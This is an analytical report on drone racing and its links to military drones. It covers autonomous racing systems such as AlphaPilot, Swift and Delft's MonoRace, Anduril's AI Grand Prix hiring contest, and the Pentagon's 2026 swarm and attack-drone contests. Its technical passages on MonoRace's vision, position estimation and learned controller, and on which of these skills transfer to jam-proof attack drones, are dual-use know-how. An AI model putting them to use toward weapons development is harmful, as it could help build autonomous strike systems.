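| Everything else, including pilot error | about 10% |

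The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows, assuming they do not overlap. On that assumption, perfect flying would have saved at most about one sortie in ten. A good pilot might also save some drones from jamming, for instance by lining up the target early and letting momentum carry the drone in. Skill may matter more with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which are immune to jamming but reportedly even harder to fly.

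Ukrainian pilots gave similar accounts. Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) interviewed nine leading operators at a military competition that May. Nearly all attributed the best pilots' success more to tactics and knowledge of electronics and Russian countermeasures than to fast reflexes. One had never seen a drone before the war and now runs five training centres. These were successful pilots talking about themselves, with no weaker group for comparison, but a person can clearly become very good without having raced.

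Armies have looked more closely at video games than at racing. Ryan said the army was studying whether gamers fly better. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of military selection tests, found that experience with flight-simulator games correlated only weakly with scores on tasks that involve tracking a moving aircraft. The highest correlation was 0.32, and none was significant among enlisted participants.

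Marine instructors in California expected gamers to do well, but more than 20% of students were failing, often because they handled the sticks too roughly. Baker's *Marines say the best attack drone pilots might be dirt bikers* reports that students who had ridden dirt bikes or driven boats adapted better to drones carrying a five-pound payload. This is only the instructors' impression, but the payload does make flying these drones different from ordinary racing. Ukraine's national championship now has a class for FPV racing with a payload, which drew 116 participants in 2026, according to LB.ua's *Pilot McQueen wins Ukrainian FPV racing championship with record-breaking time* (2026).

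Top Drone could provide better evidence if the Pentagon tracked the competitors' later work. But the public might not see the results, because the association's president, Nathan Ecelbarger, promised "closed performance reporting straight to the top".

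## Autonomous drone racing, from AlphaPilot to Abu Dhabi

Software can now fly a racing drone about as well as the best human pilots. In December 2019 the best program took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the same course. In April 2025 a program from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands beat three former world champions in Abu Dhabi. A human narrowly beat a program there in January 2026. This matters for attack drones because an aircraft that steers itself doesn't need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

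| Contest | Machine's best time | Result against humans |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaPilot final, December 2019 | 11 s | the human finished in 6 s |
| Swift's races near Zurich, June 2022 | 17.5 s for three laps | the machine won 15 of 25 races |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | 16.6 s for two laps | the machine won all three of its knockout heats |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | 12.0 s | a human won the best-of-nine final |

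The courses differed, so the times show who won each event, not how much the software improved between them.

### AlphaPilot

Early autonomous racing drones flew slower than a person walks. Eleven teams entered the first contest, at a robotics conference in 2016, and KAIST's winning drone passed 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023).

The arms company Lockheed Martin then put up much more money. In September 2018 it announced AlphaPilot, a contest run with the Drone Racing League. SAE International (2018) reported that the contest offered over $2 million in prizes, including $250,000 for the first team to beat a professional pilot. Lockheed said on the contest site HeroX that it had launched AlphaPilot with benefits from the 2017 US tax cut and wanted a "Deep Blue Moment" for flight, a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion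 in 1997.

Entry was open worldwide. *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues, 2021) reports that 424 teams registered. They had to complete a computer-vision task, race in simulation and describe their approach. Lockheed Martin accepted nine teams with 69 members, including groups affiliated with Georgia Tech and the University of California, Los Angeles (Lockheed Martin, 2019).

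Every team had to use an identical drone, so that only the software differed. AlphaPilot's drone weighed about 3 kilograms and carried four cameras. Teams had few test flights, and on race day the organisers loaded each team's program onto a refurbished drone it had never run on. Anduril has since organised a race for autonomous drones as a way to hire engineers.

The final took place in Austin, Texas. MAVLab, Delft's drone laboratory, won the $1 million grand prize with a run of 12 seconds, and the University of Zurich came second with 15. Delft's drone reached 9.2 metres a second, or about 21 miles an hour, far below the 90 miles an hour given in *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million* (Pressman, 2019). In an extra race Delft improved to 11 seconds, but the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher needed only 6, and nobody won the $250,000. Delft and Kocher flew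 the same type of drone, according to Lockheed Martin's *AlphaPilot AI Drone Innovation Challenge*, so the aircraft does not explain the gap.

Lockheed's chief technology officer, Keoki Jackson, said the most energising part was how the contest had "inspired great emerging global AI talent". Inspiring talent falls well short of hiring it, though, and the two best teams were European university laboratories that continued their own research.

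### Swift

Zurich's next system, Swift, was the first to beat champion pilots in real races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a track with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Swift's three opponents included Alex Vanover, a Drone Racing League world champion, and each had a week to practise. The human-piloted and autonomous drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

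Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time for three laps was 17.47 seconds, half a second faster than Vanover's. It lost ten races, eight because it hit a gate or the opposing drone and only two because it flew slower.

Swift had some physical advantages. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had motion sensors, whereas a pilot wearing goggles cannot feel the drone accelerate. The humans had a better camera, which took 120 images a second, compared with 30 for Swift's.

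The Zurich team also controlled the conditions. The races took place in a hangar at Dübendorf airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The team had recorded about 50 seconds of flight there with a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to measure a drone's exact position, and used the data to make its simulator more realistic. Swift relied only on its own sensors during the races, but it could fail if the lighting changed and, unlike the human pilots, it could not recover from a crash.

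### The Abu Dhabi league

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, or A2RL, removed most of that control. The Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, hosts the league and works with the Drone Champions League, a circuit for human pilots, according to Madhyamam's *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi's Autonomous Racing League showdown*. The council presumably funds the prize pool, which was $1 million in 2025 and $600,000 in 2026.

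Unlike Lockheed, the council does not make weapons, but it has close ties to people who do. Faisal Al Bannai, who has led it as secretary general, was also the first chief executive of EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned arms group. *A2RL Season2* (Klimont, 2026), a report on a Vienna student team's silver medal, mentions that the January 2026 races took place at UMEX, a trade exhibition for unmanned systems. The council also competes in the races it hosts, through a team from its own research centre, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII).

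For the 2025 season the organisers supplied the drone, a 966-gram quadcopter with a single forward-facing camera. They banned motion capture and did not let teams measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Delft's winning system, describes a hall of 100 by 30 metres with 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. In one manoeuvre, the drone flew through an upper gate, then straight down and back through the gate beneath it. The races were on 11 and 12 April 2025, although *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) wrongly dates them to November.

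Delft won the solo time trial, the drag race and the knockout tournament against humans, and its drone reached 28.2 metres a second, about 63 miles an hour. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot* reported that TII won the race between four autonomous drones.

The official results of the knockout are less clear-cut than the headlines. They give no finishing time for Delft's human opponent in any of its three heats, and none for Delft either in the final, so the judges presumably went by how far each drone had flown. Delft was certainly faster, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the best time by anyone else from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14. But finishing mattered at least as much as speed. Two other autonomous teams, including KAIST's, failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to humans who flew more slowly, in 23 and 24 seconds.

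At the A2RL Drone Championship in January 2026, TII's drone set the fastest autonomous time, 12.03 seconds to Delft's 12.83 (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*, 2026). It then raced a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, in a best-of-nine final. Kim won after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Delft won the multi-drone title, the only one of the four events it had not won in 2025 (MEA Tech Watch, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, 2026).

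### How MonoRace finds the gates

MonoRace, Delft's winning system in 2025, works from one camera, a motion sensor and a map. Bahnam and colleagues describe a program that had the size, shape and approximate position of every gate and used this information at almost every step, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that it had no preloaded map of the course.

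The camera took 90 pictures a second. To save time, the program processed only part of each picture, a square around the predicted positions of the two nearest gates. It found 36% more gate corners this way than when it shrank the whole picture to the same size.

A neural network then marked every pixel that belonged to a gate. Delft trained it on about 500 real photographs and 3,500 artificial ones, made by pasting gates onto pictures of places such as warehouses and car parks. The team varied the colours and added blur and noise so that the network would still recognise a gate in an unfamiliar hall or at high speed.

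The marked areas often had ragged or rounded corners, and a small error in locating a corner causes a large error in estimating position. So the program drew straight lines along the edges of each gate and calculated where the lines crossed. It then discarded any crossing points that did not match the expected corners.

### How it estimates position

Once the program has at least four corners, it can calculate where the camera is. A gate that looks small is far away, and if its left side looks taller than its right, the camera is to the left of it. The estimate gets worse with distance and better with more corners. Delft used this rule for the expected error:

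error = √(0.02 × d² / (n² × g))

Here d is the distance to the gate in metres, n is the number of corners and g is the number of gates. At 10 metres, the expected error is about 35 centimetres with four corners of one gate, and about 13 centimetres with eight corners spread over two gates.

At top speed the drone travelled 31 centimetres between pictures, so the program also needed readings from the drone's motion sensor, which measured acceleration 1,000 times a second. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, predicted the drone's position from these readings and corrected the prediction whenever the camera images provided a new position. It gave more weight to whichever estimate was more certain at that moment.

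There was also a delay of 17 milliseconds between the camera taking a picture and the program finishing processing it, during which a drone at top speed moves almost half a metre. MonoRace applied each correction to the moment when the camera took the picture, then recalculated the drone's movement since then. In simulation, this cut the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10.

Hard turns and vibration pushed the motion sensor past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, and its readings became useless. The drone then lost track of its position and usually crashed. Delft's team calculated the drone's expected acceleration from its motor speeds and used that figure whenever the sensor reading differed too much from it. With one version of the controller, the drone crashed in two of four flights without this correction and finished all three flights with it. Seven flights are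 too few to give a reliable crash rate, but the flight records show that both crashes had the same cause.

The camera's cable also picked up electrical interference from other parts of the drone, which damaged between 8% and 75% of the pictures on ten recorded flights. The drone completed both laps with half of its pictures damaged. When three-quarters were damaged, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, passed one gate and hit the next.

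### How the controller learned to fly

Swift, like a human racer, relied on Betaflight to turn its commands into speeds for the individual motors. In MonoRace, a neural network commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second. Its 24 inputs include the drone's speed, tilt and position relative to the next gate. The network has three layers of 64 neurons, with only about 10,000 adjustable values, and runs on the flight controller's own small chip. The European Space Agency first developed such networks for spacecraft, and ESA (2025) traces Delft's winning software to its laboratory.

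Delft trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulation. Most of the reward in a typical version came from progress towards the next gate:

progress reward = λ × min(previous distance − current distance, v × Δt)

The distances are measured to the centre of the gate, λ sets the weight of this reward, Δt is the length of a time step, and v is a speed limit. A drone earns no extra reward for flying faster than v, so the team could train cautious versions by lowering v. The network lost points for crashing, for passing a gate off-centre, for spinning quickly and for pointing the camera more than 60 degrees away from the next gate. An early version learned to switch its motors between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

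The Zurich team had narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real drone with motion capture, which the Abu Dhabi rules did not allow. The Delft team instead varied the simulated drone's properties, such as drag, motor strength and response time, at the start of every practice flight. In most versions, it varied them by 30% to 50% in either direction. The network had to learn to fly drones with a range of properties, and the real drone usually fell within that range.

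Real finishing times came close to the simulated averages, but the simulator was less useful for predicting crashes because it did not reproduce errors in the camera's position estimates. The team trained several versions for the competition. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of 43 flights. The version that won the time trial in about 17 seconds completed five of seven flights.

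Delft also found a way to correct its camera's assumed angle without outside equipment. The flexible mount shifted after crashes and repairs, and an error of two degrees was enough to spoil the position estimates. After a crash, the team flew a cautious lap, then used a program to adjust the assumed angle until the predicted positions of the gates overlapped as closely as possible with the gates in the pictures.

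Other teams found the supplied drone harder to adapt to. The University of Illinois team's software failed because the delays in the drone's sensor data varied, according to *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* (Smith, 2025).

### Which racing skills transfer to weapons

Several of these abilities would be useful in an attack drone. MonoRace flew at more than 60 miles an hour with no satellite positioning, no radio link and one simple camera, and it tolerated faulty sensors. A drone that can do this outdoors would be immune to jamming of its control signal and would require less skill to operate. The controller adds almost nothing to the cost of a drone, although MonoRace's vision software needed a separate computer with a graphics processor.

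In the Small Wars Journal, Bunker and Bunker (2026, *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*) called Delft's victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for war, referring to the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The comparison is reasonable for flying skill, even though a human won the next season's final. It is much weaker for combat, because a race leaves out most of what makes combat difficult.

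The biggest difference is the gates, which are large, rectangular and in known places. MonoRace has no other way to correct its position. Drones can also navigate by tracking ordinary features in a scene, such as the edges of objects. But *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), by another team in the league, explains that this method builds up large errors in long, fast flights, when the images blur and there are few features to follow. In *Vision-only UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems*, Novák, Petrlík and colleagues combined the two methods, using landmarks to estimate and remove these errors. A military drone crossing open country would have to rely on feature tracking, the weaker method, or find its own landmarks.

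Racing drones also fly indoors for less than half a minute, in steady light, without a payload, and with nobody trying to deceive them. The interference that MonoRace withstood came from its own cable, whereas an enemy would look for the fault that does the most damage. In 2025 MonoRace could not detect other drones, and it flew into one in the four-drone race.

Racing software does not have to recognise a target or judge whether to strike it. Gates look the same every time and stay at their mapped positions, whereas a target vehicle may be moving, camouflaged or identical to a civilian one. If a drone flies through the wrong gate, its team loses the race but nobody is harmed. A weapons developer could combine racing methods with software that recognises vehicles, but race results do not measure how well the combined system would choose targets.

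### What the researchers say about military use

Bahnam and colleagues discuss military use briefly, writing that such speeds "immediately suggest military applications", both offensive and defensive. They "hope and expect the main application to lie in the societal domain". For civilian use, they argue that most autonomous drones fly too slowly to use energy efficiently, so better control would let them travel farther. MAVLab's announcement of its win, *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, mentions delivering blood samples and defibrillators and searching after disasters, but no military use.

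The Zurich team gave similar examples, such as rescue drones that fly into burning buildings. Kaufmann and colleagues also withheld Swift's full source code "to safeguard against potential misuse", but did not say what misuse they had in mind.

Research funding for both systems was mainly civilian. Intel's Embodied AI Lab, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Research Council supported Swift. SPEAR, a European Union research project, supported parts of MonoRace, particularly its learned controller. But Delft had also won Lockheed's $1 million prize in 2019, and MonoRace's gate detector builds on the one from that contest. Delft's MAVLab had contact with the military even earlier. It has published flight data for a flapping-wing drone, recorded with a motion-capture system of the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

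This shows that a contest sponsor with military interests can benefit from research that civilian funders mostly paid for, but not that the researchers are working on weapons.

### What code and data are public

Zurich released less of Swift than Delft released of MonoRace, but it did publish an outline of the algorithms, recordings of the races and the training settings. Swift's drone was based on Agilicious, an open hardware and software design. The University of Zurich's separate collection of racing flights, *The UZH-FPV Drone Racing Dataset*, is also public. A skilled team could probably rebuild much of Swift from this material, though it would take longer than copying the code. The main training run took only 50 minutes on a single workstation.

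Delft's list of publications includes a 2026 release of data and code for MonoRace, as well as flight logs from its AlphaPilot entry. MonoRace is faster and needs less equipment than the Zurich system, whose code was withheld three years earlier to prevent misuse. TII has published labelled flight data from autonomous and human-piloted racing drones, along with specifications for rebuilding its aircraft from off-the-shelf parts.

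## Anduril's AI Grand Prix: a race used for hiring

Lockheed Martin hoped AlphaPilot would inspire new talent. In January 2026 Anduril, which builds one of the US Air Force's two new models of uncrewed wingman, announced the AI Grand Prix, a race for autonomous drones that offered the winner a job. The race had a prize pool of $500,000, and about 3,000 teams signed up.

Ten teams qualified for the final in Columbus, Ohio, which Anduril had planned for November. On 18 November, Brejlová wrote in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* ("From thousands of teams to the top ten"), a report for the Czech site Lupa.cz, that the final was less than a month away, so it may have moved to December. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report of a completed final, a winner or a hire.

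### Why Anduril wanted its own race

The idea for the race came from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who also founded the virtual-reality company Oculus. At a meeting about recruitment, someone suggested sponsoring an ordinary drone race with human pilots. Luckey told TechCrunch, as DroneXL (2026) reports, that this would be "a really dumb thing for Anduril to sponsor", because the company's central pitch is that drones no longer need a person steering each one.

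The Abu Dhabi league held its second season in the same month that Anduril created its race for software, although DroneXL reports that Anduril did so because no such event existed. The Abu Dhabi league also works with the Drone Champions League, which now operates Anduril's race. Anduril could have sponsored a team in Abu Dhabi, but running its own contest allowed it to set the entry conditions, and those conditions make the race useful for hiring.

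*Forget a degree* (Fore, 2026) quotes Luckey saying that, when hiring, he looks for people who have done projects that neither their employer nor their school asked for. An unpaid contest that takes months of spare time attracts such people. It also favours those who can afford to take part, since teams pay for their own travel.

Companies have recruited technical workers through contests for years. *Want a Job at Anduril?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Meta has run a programming contest since 2011, the payments company Stripe has hired people who did well in its hacking tournament, and Walmart has found data scientists through online competitions. Anduril has applied the method to weapons work, using a race that is also entertaining to watch on television.

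Ohio had its own reasons to take part. JobsOhio, the state's private development corporation, is one of the contest's four founding partners, along with Anduril, the Drone Champions League and the drone maker Neros. JobsOhio gave Anduril a $310 million grant in 2025 (Shillcock, 2026, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*), and Anduril's new factory near Columbus will need engineers.

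### The stages and the standard drone

Entry was free and open to individuals and teams of up to eight. Nobody needed a degree or a drone. The contest had three stages:

- In the virtual qualifiers, teams wrote programs, mainly in the Python language, to fly a simulated drone as fast as possible. The first round had a few brightly marked gates against a faded background. The second used a 3D scan of a real place and a harder course.
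- The physical qualifier took place in Costa Mesa, California, in September. Teams moved their software to real drones and flew two laps through gates in a warehouse.
- The final in Ohio was to be indoors as well, but with spectators, whose camera flashes might confuse a drone's vision.

Every team had to use the same drone, without modifications, supplied by the attack drone maker Neros. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the company was one of the two top scorers in the second phase of a Pentagon contest. According to the AI Grand Prix website, the racing drone has one forward-facing camera, motion sensors and a small computer for running AI software. It has no laser scanner, and teams should expect to fly without position data. The drone can connect to Wi-Fi, but a team using the connection to steer it would face disqualification.

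Delft's winning program in Abu Dhabi started with the approximate position of every gate. Anduril's entrants could expect rough positions at most, and Brejlová reports that nobody in California knew beforehand exactly where the gates would be. This makes the task somewhat more like flying in an unfamiliar place, though a gate 1.5 metres square in steady light is still easy to recognise.

The drone's military origins complicated an international contest. The AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* state that the aircraft, its software and its technical data are subject to US export controls, so the organisers reserved the right to give practice drones only to people who met the legal requirements. They acknowledged that this could treat teams unequally, but decided in advance that it would not affect anyone's chances. That is doubtful, because practising on the real aircraft is a clear advantage.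 In California, at least, every team, including the foreign ones, had four drones.

### From 3,000 teams to one job

| Stage | Number | Share of all teams |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | about 3,000 teams | 100% |
| Physical qualifier | 15 teams | 0.5% |
| Final | 10 teams | 0.3% |
| Job on offer | 1 | one job per 3,000 teams |

Anduril had hoped for at least 50 teams and got about 3,000. On paper, its contest was roughly four times as selective as AlphaPilot, which had accepted about 2% of its teams. Serious entrants probably had better odds than the table suggests, because signing up was free and some teams may never have completed a simulated lap.

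Nearly all the eliminations took place in simulation, where an extra entrant costs the organiser very little. Two-thirds of the 15 teams that flew real drones advanced. The rules also let teams backed by the founding partners or other sponsors skip the simulator and go straight to the physical qualifier. It is unclear whether any team did so, though Brejlová reports that the 15 teams came through the virtual rounds.

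The ten finalists share the $500,000 prize pool. Each finalist team gets at least $5,000, or $625 a person for a team of eight, which might not cover their flights. Divided among all entrants, the pool comes to about $167 a team. Anduril and its partners also had to pay for the simulator, the drones and the events, which cost several times as much as the prizes if DARPA's contests are a guide.

Anduril has described the job prize in different ways. The contest's website advertises the chance to "Win a Job at Anduril". The launch press release, published by the Drone Champions League as *AI Grand Prix*, offers only a chance to skip the usual recruiting process and interview directly with hiring managers. Under the rules, the winner is "eligible to receive an offer", subject to several conditions. If a team wins, only one member can have the job, and the rules do not explain how Anduril would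 choose that person. An entrant who read only the website could reasonably have expected more than the rules provide.

### Why one job understates the recruiting

By taking part, entrants "irrevocably consent to be contacted" by the recruiting staff of the "Sponsor" and its affiliates. The rules do not define the sponsor, but it is presumably Anduril. This clause, at the end of a section on publicity, is the most important one in the rules for recruitment, and it applies to everyone who takes part, including people eliminated in the first round.

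Teams can have one to eight members, so 3,000 teams would include between 3,000 and 24,000 people. At an average of two per team, Anduril would have 6,000 names, almost as many as the 7,000 people it employed in February 2026, by Fore's count. It would also know how fast each team's software flew, which is more useful to a recruiter than a list of names.

Anduril could learn much more about the people who reached California. According to the website, staff would screen the best university entrants there in person for internships and entry-level jobs. Fifteen teams could have brought up to 120 people. One Georgia Tech competitor expected to work from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. during the roughly week-long qualifier, so Anduril could watch candidates solve problems for far longer than in a job interview.

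Anduril has much weaker rights to the software. Entrants keep ownership of their code, and the organisers may use it only to run, monitor and judge the contest. The organisers lose access when a team stops competing, or at the latest when the 2026 season closes. On a plain reading, these terms bar Anduril from building an entrant's code into a weapon, or even studying it to assess a job candidate. DroneXL also notes that software for a small Neros drone would not transfer directly to Anduril's aircraft. The contest can therefore help Anduril recruit without giving it any technology. Any benefit to the armed forces would have to come later, through the people Anduril hires or the products that entrants sell.

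Other researchers may also learn little from the race. DARPA published the teams' technical papers in 2005, but Anduril's rules forbid entrants from releasing any information about the competition without the company's written approval. Teams own their code, but it isn't clear whether they could publish it with an account of how it performed in the race. Some competitors have described their methods to reporters in general terms, so Anduril either approves such interviews or tolerates them.

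### Who may enter and who may be hired

The rules ban Russian citizens, even as spectators. Luckey justified the ban by saying that Russia is invading Europe and that the football World Cup excludes Russia too, while the rules cite US security and trade restrictions. The ban depends on citizenship alone, so it excludes a Russian engineer who fled the war as well as one who works for the Russian army. Entrants had to prove their citizenship only before the physical qualifier, so the ban would have been hard to enforce in the simulator.

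Chinese citizens may enter, but accounts differ on whether a Chinese winner could get the job. Semafor's *Anduril launches new drone racing competition* (2026) reported that a winner from China would be ineligible for the job because of national security concerns. Luckey described a narrower restriction, telling TechCrunch that people who work for the Chinese military could not get a job at Anduril.

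The rules do not mention China. They set the same condition for everyone who is not a "U.S. Person": Anduril must have a "business-critical role" open in that person's country of citizenship. An American arms company is very unlikely to be hiring in China, so Semafor is probably right about what would happen to most Chinese winners. The rule might not stop a Chinese citizen who lives permanently in the United States, because American export law counts permanent residents as US persons.

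The condition also affects citizens of friendly countries. A Czech winner could get the job only if Anduril had a suitable opening in the Czech Republic. Rumage wrote that the winner must be able to get a US security clearance, but under the rules as of June 2026, only some posts require one. People from almost anywhere in the world can enter the contest, but realistically only Americans, permanent residents and people from the few countries where Anduril is hiring can get the job.

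Winners who cannot take the job or do not want it receive $10,000 each instead, up to $80,000 for a full team. According to the website, if Anduril hires a winner, that winner's teammates also receive the money.

The competition has no minimum age. A parent must register children under 14, while those aged 14 to 17 can register themselves and then give a parent's contact details. All minors need written parental consent before they compete. A minor on the winning team automatically gets the $10,000, and Anduril offers to discuss an "externship", a short work placement, if the family is interested.

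The rules' provisions on what happens to minors after the contest are hard to reconcile. The clause on recruiters makes no exception for age, but Anduril also promises never to keep minors' personal information in digital form in connection with the contest. If it honors that promise, its recruiters would struggle to contact younger entrants later, though the rules do not forbid them to try.

### A student team and a defence start-up

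AI of Sauron, a team from Georgia Tech, is close to the kind of entrant a recruiter would want. *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) describes four doctoral students and a recent graduate who formed the team in June and worked on it at weekends. They became more serious when the first ranking put them in the top ten, and finished the virtual rounds in seventh place with a lap of about 17 seconds.

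The team used conventional methods rather than reinforcement learning because it expected them to transfer better from simulation to a real drone. In these methods, engineers write down how the drone moves and calculate its commands from that. An employer would want to see this kind of judgement, which a CV would not reveal.

None of the members told Troha they had entered to get a job at Anduril. "We're just doing it for fun," said Alexander Gross, one of the students, who also looked forward to meeting people from other countries. A professor who helped pay for Gross's trip saw it as a chance for career development. The article is university publicity, so students might not have volunteered any doubts or enthusiasm about working for an arms company.

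The Czech team, Remānguys, had a military purpose from the start. Its founders, Štěpán Kaiser and Jan Sechovec, had worked on streaming video games over long distances and found that players stop noticing the delay once it falls below about 30 milliseconds. They realised that drone pilots at the front have a similar problem, and that streaming could let them work from thousands of kilometres away. They then decided to do without the pilot, partly because drone operators are scarce. The third member is Sechovec's 16-year-old son, who flies drones and writes software.

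In California the Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time, flew through it carefully, then searched for the next. Kaiser compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner going round a flat. A team from Kazakhstan flew at full speed and hit the frame of the first gate. Any team that wrecked all four of its drones was out. The Czechs lost two and came ninth, which was enough to reach the final.

The job is probably worth less to Remānguys than to a student. Kaiser and Sechovec already run a company, and the son is too young for Anduril to hire. Counting hires would miss other benefits, since a good result could still help Remānguys find customers, investors or partners, and Anduril would meet a possible supplier.

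### No public record of hires

There is no public evidence so far that Anduril has hired anyone through the contest, either the winner or anyone screened in California. But the qualifier took place only in September, and students may not be free to start work until they graduate. Anduril did not answer Rumage's questions about the contest, and it did not answer Fore's before publication.

Whether the winner got a job will be easy to check after the final, because Anduril has good reason to publicise it. Other hires will be much harder to trace. If a student who failed in the first round joins the company two years later after a recruiter emails them, only Anduril will know that the race played a part.

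## The Pentagon's 2026 contests: software for drone swarms and orders for attack drones

Unlike Anduril's race, which offered its winner a job, two Pentagon contests in 2026 offered companies a chance to sell to the military. The Orchestrator challenge, launched in January, is for software that lets one person direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. It had no publicly announced winner by early December. The Drone Dominance Gauntlets are flying trials for cheap attack drones, and a company's ranking determines how many drones the Pentagon buys from it. As a result of the Gauntlets, the Pentagon has ordered or plans to order about 90,000 drones.

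The contests address both the supply of drones and the shortage of people to operate them. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), Ukrainian units need a soldier to operate each drone, and commanders can rarely spare that many people. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, so it will need either a great many trained pilots or software that lets one person direct several aircraft.

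### What the Orchestrator has to do

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched the challenge with the navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The group continues the work of Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly, which missed a delivery target in August 2025.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* gives sample commands from DIU's guidance to companies, including "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which means a diagonal line running back and to the left from the leading craft. The software has to recognise the words, work out a position for each craft and send each one a route. If neighbouring craft are 50 metres apart on a 45-degree diagonal, for example, the third belongs about 71 metres behind the leader and 71 metres to its left. The swarm may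 include boats and aircraft from different makers, so the software also has to put each order into a form that the vehicle accepts.

Another sample command is harder to carry out because it is conditional. It tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To obey it, the system needs a definition of a threat, a way to detect one and a rule for what to do next. Even software that only translates such an order therefore helps determine how the vehicles behave.

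The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) requires in its announcement that the human commander always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. But DIU's guidance also says that jamming or terrain will sometimes cut the radio link, and that the software may eventually have to run with no connection to outside computers. While the link is down, the commander could neither see what the vehicles were doing nor stop them. DIU requires the display to show when contact is poor, "preventing false assumptions of control", but this warning would not restore the commander's control.

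Earlier demonstrations were much simpler. In the navy's SWARM event, about a dozen autonomous boats carried out basic manoeuvres, and the navy's LOCUST drones followed choreographed ones. Five days before the Orchestrator launch, the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leading drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

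### Twelve days to apply

DIU opened the challenge on 13 January and closed it on 25 January. Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of learning they had been selected. By contrast, DARPA announced its second desert race about 19 months before it began, which gave new teams time to build a vehicle. DIU asked for "market-ready" software, and only companies that already had most of it could meet the timetable.

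The contest has five phases, which DIU calls sprints. The first involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The Pentagon says the later sprints include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which presumably covers an attack from take-off to impact. A company that fails a sprint leaves the contest, and no newcomer can join after the first.

The prize is up to $100 million, divided among several companies, but the business that might follow is far larger. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and the whole prize is less than 0.2% of that amount.

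### The AI laboratories that applied

The Pentagon did not announce whom it selected. Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) called the contest "secretive". Early reports were incomplete. Google and Anthropic had applied, but in February Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described xAI as the only leading AI laboratory bidding, apart from a limited role for OpenAI.

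| Laboratory | Reported role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, with SpaceX | the whole project | selected |
| OpenAI | turning voice commands into digital instructions, as a partner in two bids | both bids selected |
| Google | not reported in detail | selected, then withdrew |
| Anthropic | translating a commander's intent and coordinating the drones | not selected |

The data-analysis company Palantir was another reported entrant.

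xAI and SpaceX, whose founder Elon Musk once opposed autonomous weapons, took on the most. They are working together across the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

OpenAI accepted a narrower task. One of the two bids it joined was led by Applied Intuition, a defence contractor that makes autonomous vehicles. People familiar with the arrangement told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. A spokesperson said any support would stay within the company's usage policies. Several defence officials, worried about putting generative AI into weapons, told Bloomberg they wanted it only to translate commands. Even with that limit, a wrong translation can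 send armed vehicles to the wrong place, as the order about Line Bravo suggests.

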